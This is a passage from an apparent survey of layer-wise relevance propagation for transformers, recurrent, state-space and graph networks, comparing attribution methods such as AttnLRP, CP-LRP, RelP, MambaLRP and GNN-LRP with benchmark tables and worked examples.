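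AtMan runs the model once per token, so both LRP methods are faster on long texts, but they need more memory. With four 40 GB GPUs, AtMan could explain a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with a full context of 4,096 tokens, while LRP could not.

### Comparing relevance with leaving out one token

You and colleagues questioned both of AttnLRP's main additions, the equal split and the softmax rule. Their example for the equal split is the product 2·3·4 = 24, which a network can compute in two ways:

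| Computation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the equal-split rule assigns half of the 24 to 4 and divides the other half between 2 and 3. Computing the product as 2 × (3 × 4) swaps the relevances of 2 and 4, although both networks compute the same function. This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that equivalent networks get the same explanation. If the network multiplied all three numbers in a single step, the rule would assign 8 to each.

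To see how much this matters in a network, You and colleagues trained a small digit classifier using attention without softmax. The product of queries, keys and values can then be grouped either way without changing the output. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two groupings had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer applies softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is there.

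They tested the softmax rule on BERT, a language model that had been trained further to classify film reviews. Their yardstick was leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time and records the change in the predicted class's logit. They also measured the gap between the two removal curves:

| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
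| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, which consists of short texts, but the two methods agree with it almost equally well on the longer IMDB reviews. AttnLRP has the better removal gap on SST, and CP-LRP has the better one on IMDB.

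You et al. suggest two sources of error in the softmax rule. If all matching scores are the same, the attention weights are uniform by default, and the rule may spread relevance over tokens that contributed nothing. The rule also relies on a linear approximation, so it can miss the large effect of removing a token.

They also tried skipping the softmax rule in only some of BERT's 12 layers, and concluded that the rule does the most harm in the middle and later ones. The SST results support this, since skipping the rule in the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, while skipping it in the first six raised the correlation only to 0.29. On IMDB, however, the correlation was highest, at 0.30, when they skipped the rule in the first seven to nine layers, and it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 when they skipped the rule only in the last two.

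Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard for comparison, because it gives low scores to words that can replace each other, such as "wonderful" and "superb" in the same review. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking had about half the removal gap of either LRP method. Part of this difference may come from the test, which removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore does not by itself show that AttnLRP is wrong.

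### The best method depends on the model family

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used English subject-verb agreement to judge explanations. A model choosing between "is" and "are" should rely on the subject. They collected about 29,000 real sentences and explained the difference between the predicted verb form's logit and the alternative's.

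Besides CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they tested ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit among the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. Like CP-LRP, it treats the attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward layers any further back. The table gives the fraction of sentences in which at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
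|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it does worse than both methods that treat the attention weights as constants. On BERT base, the size of the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP. Two other measures ranked the methods in mostly the same order within each model family. Nearly every method scored at or below chance on a measure based on the sign of the relevance, which Arras and colleagues take as evidence that the measure is unsuitable.

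They could not explain the differences between model families. Gates in the feed-forward layers can be at most part of the explanation. Llama has them and GPT-2 doesn't, and AttnLRP's rules for gates improved the scores on LLaMA 2, but AttnLRP also beats CP-LRP on BERT, which has no such gates. The ranking on BERT also depends on the metric, since CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on the same kind of model.

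Arras and colleagues also simplified AttnLRP's implementation. Lee and colleagues note that the original software needs a separate modified copy of every supported architecture. The simpler version replaces a product a·b with the sum of two halves and treats one half as a constant. This keeps the value the same but halves the gradient, so an ordinary gradient × input computation returns AttnLRP's relevances. The simpler version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

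### Relevance for a token's position

On its own, attention would treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so transformers encode each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's vector at the input. Others, including the Llama models, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position.

*Revisiting LRP* adds rules that give positional information its own relevance. Where the model adds a position vector to the token's vector, LRP-ε splits the relevance in proportion to the two parts. For example, if an entry of the token's vector is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the token part gets 6 and the position part gets 2. Where the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, the position in each layer receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated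 key. The other operations use the AttnLRP rules, and each token's final score combines the token and position relevance.

On LLaMA 2 with film reviews, the combined method raised the area under the curve for adding the most relevant tokens first from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. Position relevance alone scored 0.771. The combined method also reduced the squared error between the model's original and altered outputs by 14.5%. For TinyLlama, a smaller model, the paper reports a 51% reduction in error, which position relevance achieved alone; the combined method achieved 39%. On LLaMA 3, the gains for next-word prediction on Wikipedia text were small, from 0.559 to 0.562.

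The combined method did better on all three vision transformers when the test removed the least relevant patches first. When the test removed the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in half of the comparisons.

The final step also weakens the paper's argument from conservation. To get one score per token, the method adds up only the positive relevances and discards the negative ones, so the scores no longer have to sum to the logit. Without this step, the score on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP. The gain therefore comes from both the position rules and how the method combines the relevances.

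### Newer architectures and the remaining disagreements

Many recent vision transformers restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) groups the operations in these models into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements such as dividing an image into windows. Merging patches, for example, means joining their vectors and applying a linear map. Like CP-LRP, the method treats the attention weights as constants.

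When Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five such models without new rules, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times larger. The heatmaps still highlighted the object, because relevances that sum to zero still have a highest point. Checking the total revealed this fault, which a test of location alone would have missed.

With HiLRP on EfficientViT, the most relevant pixel lay inside the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. But Nishankar and colleagues point out that on datasets with large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the image scores almost perfectly on this measure. Some architectures, such as state-space models, which combine tokens without attention, still need further rules.

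Researchers now largely agree that relevance should pass through normalisation as if the scaling factor were constant, but they still disagree about the softmax. *Playing the Network Backward* mentions DAVE, another method from 2026 that holds the attention weights fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) instead uses a separate rule for the softmax because each of its outputs depends on all the inputs.

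There is also no settled rule for dividing relevance between multiplied activations. The result of an equal split depends on how the network's products are grouped, and CP-LRP avoids the split only by assigning all the relevance to the values in advance. You et al. propose treating larger parts of the attention computation as a single block, much as canonization merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer, but they have not developed such a rule.

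The choice also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know why a head attended to a particular token needs AttnLRP, because CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance. For a heatmap of an ordinary vision transformer, the two methods score almost the same, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax when computing time matters.

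## Scoring neurons and circuits inside a network

The backward pass computes a relevance score for every hidden neuron before it reaches the input. A heatmap omits these scores, but they can show which parts of a network produced a prediction. Researchers can test the scores by changing a neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

### Following relevance through one neuron

In the example network, LRP-0 gave x1 a relevance of 0 because its shares through h1 and h2, 4 and −4, cancel. Setting the relevance of h2 to zero before continuing the backward pass removes the −4 and leaves x1 with 4 and x2 with 2. The resulting heatmap shows x1's positive contribution to the output through h1, which is canceled out in the ordinary heatmap.

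*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* turns this into a general method. The user chooses a set θ of neurons in a layer, and the rule becomes

R(j←k | θ) = (z_jk / z_k) · R_k if neuron k is in θ, and 0 otherwise.

In image classifiers, θ usually contains a filter, the group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions. Restricting relevance to one filter in each of two layers shows how much the lower filter contributes through the higher one.

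A heatmap for one filter shows where it mattered, but not what it detects. To find that out, researchers usually collect the images that activate the filter most. Concept relevance propagation instead collects the images in which the filter has the most relevance for a class, because a filter can be very active without affecting the prediction. In VGG-16, for example, several filters responded to buttons and keys, with partly similar activations on the same photographs, and would have looked redundant from their activations alone. But when the explained class was "remote control", the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed.

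The paper also reports a user study with two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants had to judge from explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. With filter heatmaps and example images, they recognised the influence in 89% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. With Grad-CAM the figures were 75% and 53%, and with integrated gradients 54% and 50%, which is close to guessing. But participants rated the filter explanations as the least clear.

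The border study had a known correct answer. Names for filters, such as "fur" or "red spot", have weaker support because people chose them by looking at a few example images.

### Activation patching and its approximations

Activation patching measures a component's effect by intervention. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes. Let a be the component's activation on the original input, a′ its activation on the other input, and L a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits. Then

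effect = L(original input, with a replaced by a′) − L(original input).

This takes a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the factor c that LRP computes when it writes relevance as R = a·c:

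effect ≈ (a′ − a) · c.

In the example network, changing the component x1 from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 2, so the true effect is −3. The gradient for x1 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gave x1 a relevance of 2.91, so c is 1.45 and the predicted effect is −2.91.

With LRP-0, c equals the gradient in this network, so the prediction is 0 again. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for the linear layers of their transformers, so any improvement must come from their other rules. In normalisation layers, they treated the scaling factor as a constant. At activation functions, they multiplied by f(z)/z instead of the slope, and at gates they split relevance equally. They used no special rule for attention.

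They tested this on sentences such as "Then, Bob and Ann went to the park. Bob gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Ann". In the paired prompt, the two names swap roles. The table gives the correlation with true activation patching over 100 such pairs, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
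|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
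| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

RelP is better in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The gains are largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The gradient was usually already accurate for attention outputs. RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, but one model isn't enough to tell whether RelP's accuracy falls with size. The researchers added up the scores within each component before comparing them, so these correlations are weak evidence about single neurons.

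*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related backward pass that needs no second input. Its scores for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. But the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Scores like these are therefore better for shortlisting components than for ranking a whole network.

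Neurons shortlisted by attribution scores still need to be tested. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used an LRP-modified gradient to find the 16 attention-head neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that should most improve English-to-French translation. When they changed some of these neurons one at a time, a few of the changes lowered the logit of the correct word. The best change to one neuron also depended on how they changed another. A first-order score can't capture either effect, so they used the scores only as a starting point and then adjusted the neurons together while measuring the model's output. Across 12 tasks, changing 1 to 64 neurons was typically enough to make a model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

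### Small circuits of neurons

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Many researchers doubted that single neurons could form small circuits, because a concept may be spread over many neurons. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' results on Pythia-70M seemed to support this doubt. About 100 such features accounted for most of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.

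Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons used the outputs of each feed-forward layer, after its last matrix has mixed the activations together. They instead used the activations before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller on Llama 3.1 8B.

They judged a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

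(m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged).

If the three values of m are 4.8, 1 and 5, the faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is computed by averaging out the circuit instead and keeping the rest of the model. It should be close to 0, since otherwise the rest can still do the task.

Neuron circuits selected with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. RelP eliminated this difference using one backward pass instead of ten, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This version of RelP also treats the attention weights as constants. The connections were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most relevant neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

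Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions generated by another model, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling five of the groups changed the top answer in line with their supposed roles, but scaling the "state" group did not change it.

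They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. These interventions confirm that the neurons affect the answer. The only evidence for the "state" group is its relevance and its description.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can pass such tests and still not be a good description of how a model does a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked whether circuits stay the same across examples of a task and differ between tasks. They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores, and they defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of its examples.

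They compared RelP with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Each method scored either whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) or single feed-forward neurons:

| Measure | Components, RelP | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | 78.4% | 88.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
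| Necessity | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 5.4 | 0.7 | 26.8 | 29.4 |

Necessity is how much more accuracy a model loses when the circuit is set to zero than when a random set of the same size and type is, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more performance on a task drops when the model loses that task's circuit than when it loses another task's.

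Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they contain only a small part of what RelP selects for any one example. The 200-neuron circuit for verbs may therefore have worked partly because the test sentences all followed a few templates.

RelP's component circuits had low necessity, meaning that removing them did only slightly more damage than removing random ones. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on RelP's correlation with patching. EAP-IG did much better on necessity, but part of its lead may come from the feed-forward blocks that make up a large share of its circuits, since zeroing those blocks damages every task about equally. For neurons, the two methods were equally good at finding necessary units.

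But RelP and EAP-IG didn't find the same units. Their task circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A claim that a certain set of neurons is "the" circuit for a task therefore depends heavily on the scoring method, even when removing the set hurts performance.

### Choosing neurons to mask or prune

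Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used AttnLRP to look for neurons in LLaMA 2 that serve a particular language. For each neuron, they collected its relevance over many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They selected it for a language if a few texts in that language gave it unusually extreme relevance. They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy on a test in each language:

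| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| English set | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 |
| Vietnamese set | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Chinese set | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| Random set, as large as the Chinese set | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

The Vietnamese set has the clearest effect on its own language, but it hurts English almost as much as the English set does. The Chinese set hurts Vietnamese more than Chinese, and it hurts Chinese less than a random set of the same size does. On Le and Li's combined measure, the Chinese set scores 0.078 and the random set 0.153, although they write that their method consistently beats random masking at targeting a language. The experiment confirms that many of the selected neurons matter, but not that they are specific to one language.

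Relevance can also guide pruning, which permanently removes parts of a network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite work from 2025 that used LRP to compress language models and to isolate circuits. Pruning risks removing a unit that seems dispensable for one purpose but is needed for another. In VGG-16, concept relevance propagation revealed a filter that helped the model recognise several classes by watermarks on their photographs. The same filter also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could harm predictions that rely on those features.

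### Using relevance while a model generates text

Models that answer questions about images or sounds sometimes describe things that aren't there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* connects this to low relevance of the image or audio tokens compared with the text. Its method, LIME, tries to correct the imbalance before each new token. It computes the relevance of all input tokens with AttnLRP, then adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers to move relevance toward the image or audio. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones. LIME repeats this for a few steps, generates the token and discards the adjustments, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

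LIME raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph from 79.8% to 87.9%. MemVR, a competing method that doesn't use relevance, reached 86.9%. In a captioning test, LIME reduced the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object from 52% to 42.7%, but recall of the objects that were present also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. With MemVR, 46.6% of captions mentioned a nonexistent object, and recall was 80.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL, LIME reduced the share of captions with nonexistent objects from 25.6% to 21.2%, and recall rose slightly. LIME also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about randomly chosen sounds from 56.2% to 63.4%.

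The image's share of the relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on LLaVA-1.5, but LIME optimises this share, so the rise is not independent evidence that the model uses the image more. The share of image relevance inside the queried object's bounding box also rose, from 0.27 to 0.35, which is more informative because LIME treats all parts of the image alike. The improvement in accuracy shows that the adjustments help, but similar results from MemVR suggest that relevance is not essential for this. LIME also takes a lot of computation, because it differentiates through the relevance calculation several times for every token it generates.

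## Recurrent, graph, similarity and unsupervised models

The basic LRP rules assume that neurons add up activations multiplied by fixed weights, and that the task is to divide one score among individual input features. Many models don't fit these assumptions. Recurrent networks multiply activations together, graph networks reuse their input in every layer, similarity models compare two inputs, and clustering algorithms have no neurons.

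### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network does this with memory cells. The state c of a cell changes at each step t according to

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·z_t.

The signal z_t comes from the current input and the cells' previous outputs. The input gate i_t and the forget gate f_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the signal enters the cell and how much of the old state remains. An output gate then controls how much of the state leaves the cell.

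LRP can treat the steps of a recurrent network as successive layers and use LRP-ε for the sums. The products of a gate and a signal need another rule because, as in attention, both factors depend on the input. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, arguing that a gate only controls the flow of information.

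Other researchers split the product's relevance between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their values. The proportional rule can inflate the relevance when the two values nearly cancel. For example, a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 sum to 0.1, so the gate gets 5 times the product's relevance and the signal gets −4 times, although the network never adds these two numbers.

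Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) justify the signal rule with deep Taylor decomposition in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so its product with the signal is zero only if the signal is. The nearest root point therefore differs from the input only in the signal, and the gate gets no relevance. The result is exact if the signal has a ReLU or no activation function, but only approximate for the usual tanh.

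Under this rule, the relevance of an early step shrinks with every forget gate on the way back. If the forget gate is always 0.9, a signal from 20 steps earlier counts for only 12% of its original value, the same fraction that the cell keeps in the forward pass.

### Testing the gate rule on arithmetic and film reviews

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tested these rules on a task where the correct explanation is known. Each step of a sequence held a number in one of two slots. Only two numbers were in the slot that mattered, and the network had to add them or subtract the later one from the earlier one. A correct explanation gives each of these two numbers a relevance proportional to its value, with a negative sign for the number subtracted, and gives the other steps no relevance.

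They trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell for each task. For addition, the signal rule, gradient × input, occlusion and contextual decomposition all gave relevances with correlations above 0.999 with the two numbers. Contextual decomposition is a method for LSTMs that tracks one word's contribution through the forward pass. Subtraction was harder because the order matters:

| Method | Correlation with earlier number | Correlation with later number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
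|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed because the networks had never seen a sequence with one of the two numbers missing. One likely reason the equal split failed is that a sigmoid gate equals 0.5 when its total is zero. The gate can then receive a lot of relevance, which LRP-0 divides by a total close to zero.

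Gradient × input passed this test too, but did worse on real text. The researchers took an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes with 46.3% accuracy, and removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. They scaled the change in accuracy so that removing random words scored 0 and removing words ranked by occlusion scored 100:

| Method | Most relevant words removed | Least relevant words removed |
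|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The first column gives the fall in accuracy on sentences that were initially classified correctly, and the second gives the rise on sentences that were initially misclassified. Occlusion has an advantage here because it ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test uses.

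A separate group obtained similar results. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, tested explanations of subject-verb agreement. LRP and DeepLIFT, both using the signal rule for products, performed best.

The signal rule fails when a gate carries information of its own. In a simple game from *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, each coin an agent collects earns a reward only after the agent has picked up a moneybag. A modified LSTM learned to predict the total reward by opening its input gate once the agent had the moneybag. The signal rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to picking up the moneybag, while the equal and proportional splits did assign relevance to it. The signal rule's results on the arithmetic tasks also got worse in LSTMs with more memory cells, possibly because the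 gates then helped to store the numbers.

### State-space models

Mamba is a newer kind of sequence model whose computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Its core is a state-space model, which updates a state h and computes an output y at each step:

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t.

Mamba computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input, which lets it select what to keep in the state. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found three places where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance and proposed a new rule for each.

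In the state-space model itself, they treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants, so LRP-0 applies. Suppose the old state is 2, the new input is 3, A_t is 0.5 and B_t is 1. The new state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 1 + 3 = 4, and if it has a relevance of 8, the old state gets 2 and the input gets 6. They also treat the sigmoid as a constant in the activation function, SiLU, which multiplies x by a sigmoid of x.

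Each Mamba block multiplies the state-space output by a gate computed from the same input. Gradient × input would double the relevance at this product, so MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors, as AttnLRP does. Like CP-LRP, it needs only a modified gradient × input computation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap between removing the least relevant and the most relevant features first. Leaving out one rule at a time gave these results:

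| Rules used | Film reviews (SST-2) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-space rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

On ImageNet, the best competing method, which treats Mamba as a form of attention, scored 2.676. MambaLRP also did best on four text datasets, with language models of three sizes.

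Giving the gate no relevance, which worked for LSTMs, reduced the scores to 1.577 and 3.592. The results may differ because Mamba and LSTMs use different activation functions in their gates. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, which outputs zero when its total input is zero, so the gate's relevance shrinks along with the total. Dividing by a small total therefore doesn't cause the problem it causes with a sigmoid gate. A rule for products that works in one architecture still needs testing in another.

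In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) compared MambaLRP with a DeepLIFT-style method on VMamba, an image classifier that scans each image in four directions. Their method divides the difference from a reference and also assigns relevance to A_t, B_t and C_t. When three numbers are multiplied, it gives each its Shapley value, which, unlike repeated equal splits, doesn't depend on how the network groups the multiplication. The grouping mattered little in VMamba, where heatmaps made by splitting the product in two steps had rank correlations above 0.99 with those from the direct rule.

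On 1,000 images, with removed pixels replaced by the average colour, the gap between the two removal orders was as follows for a small and a larger VMamba:

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |

When they replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image instead, MambaLIFT's lead nearly disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.00 to 0.12 on the small model and −0.03 to 0.09 on the larger one. MambaLIFT also took at least 3.2 seconds per image on the small model, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP. The experiment, run by researchers who had no part in developing MambaLRP, therefore supports MambaLRP at least as much as it supports MambaLIFT.

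MambaLIFT conserves relevance almost perfectly, but its scores for internal mechanisms poorly predict the effects of intervening on them. With noise references, it attributed 30% of the explained difference to information carried in the state from earlier steps. When Kakati and Puhan blocked this information throughout the network, the class's logit rose by 29% of the explained difference on average instead of falling.

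### Walks through a graph

A graph neural network takes nodes and the edges between them as input. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges can be chemical bonds. For each node, a layer adds up the values of the node's neighbours, usually along with its own, and applies a small neural network to the sum. After several layers, a node holds information from distant parts of the graph.

In a graph neural network, ordinary LRP can pass relevance back to the nodes' initial values, but those scores don't show whether a node mattered by itself or by passing on information from other nodes. The edges also enter the calculation in every layer, so the output depends on products of edges, and separate scores for each edge can't describe their joint effect.

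*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduces GNN-LRP, a method that assigns relevance to walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information can travel from the input to the output. GNN-LRP uses the usual propagation rules but continues from only one chosen node in each layer.

For example, suppose that node A is connected to B, and B to C. Their initial values are 1, 2 and 3. In each of two layers, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, and the output is the final value of C:

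layer 1: A = 1 + 2 = 3, B = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, C = 2 + 3 = 5

layer 2: C = 6 + 5 = 11

To score the walk A → B → C, start with the 11 at C. Of this, 6 came from B and 5 from C itself. Following only B, its 6 consists of 1 from A, 2 from B and 3 from C. The walk from A therefore gets a relevance of 1. All the walks that end at C are:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | 1 |
| B → B → C | 2 |
| C → B → C | 3 |
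| B → C → C | 2 |
| C → C → C | 3 |

Adding up walks by their starting node gives the ordinary LRP scores of 1 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, which make B look less important than C's initial value. But removing B would leave C with only its own 3, so the output would fall by 8, the sum of the four walks that pass through B.

In a real network, each node has many neurons. Write capital letters for nodes, small letters for their neurons, and λ_JK for the strength of the edge from J to K. The relevance that neuron j of node J gets for a walk continuing through K and L is

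R_j(K, L, …) = Σ_{k in K} [ λ_JK·a_j·w_jk / Σ_I Σ_{i in I} λ_IK·a_i·w_ik ] · R_k(L, …).

LRP-γ replaces the weights w with weights whose positive parts are enlarged. Schnake and colleagues also derive the walks from a higher-order Taylor expansion. For a ReLU network without biases, this expansion divides the whole output among groups of edges.

They tested GNN-LRP by letting each explanation choose the order in which to add nodes to an empty graph, aiming to raise the output as fast as possible, or to remove nodes from the full graph while changing the output as little as possible. The models included a network that classified artificial graphs, one that judged the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure, and VGG-16, treated as a graph of positions on a 14 by 14 grid. Higher is better for adding nodes, and lower for removing them:

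| Task | GNN-LRP | LRP for single nodes | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, adding | 3.92 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Sentiment, adding | 20.05 | 19.58 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| VGG-16, adding | 14.04 | 13.18 | – | 7.90 |
| Artificial graphs, removing | 2.85 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Sentiment, removing | 20.12 | 21.16 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| VGG-16, removing | 6.05 | 6.67 | – | 11.47 |

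GNNExplainer searches for the edges that best support the prediction. It did slightly better than GNN-LRP in the sentiment test that added nodes, but worse in the other comparisons. Scoring walks consistently worked better than using LRP to score single nodes, which is good evidence that the interactions the walks describe affect the output.

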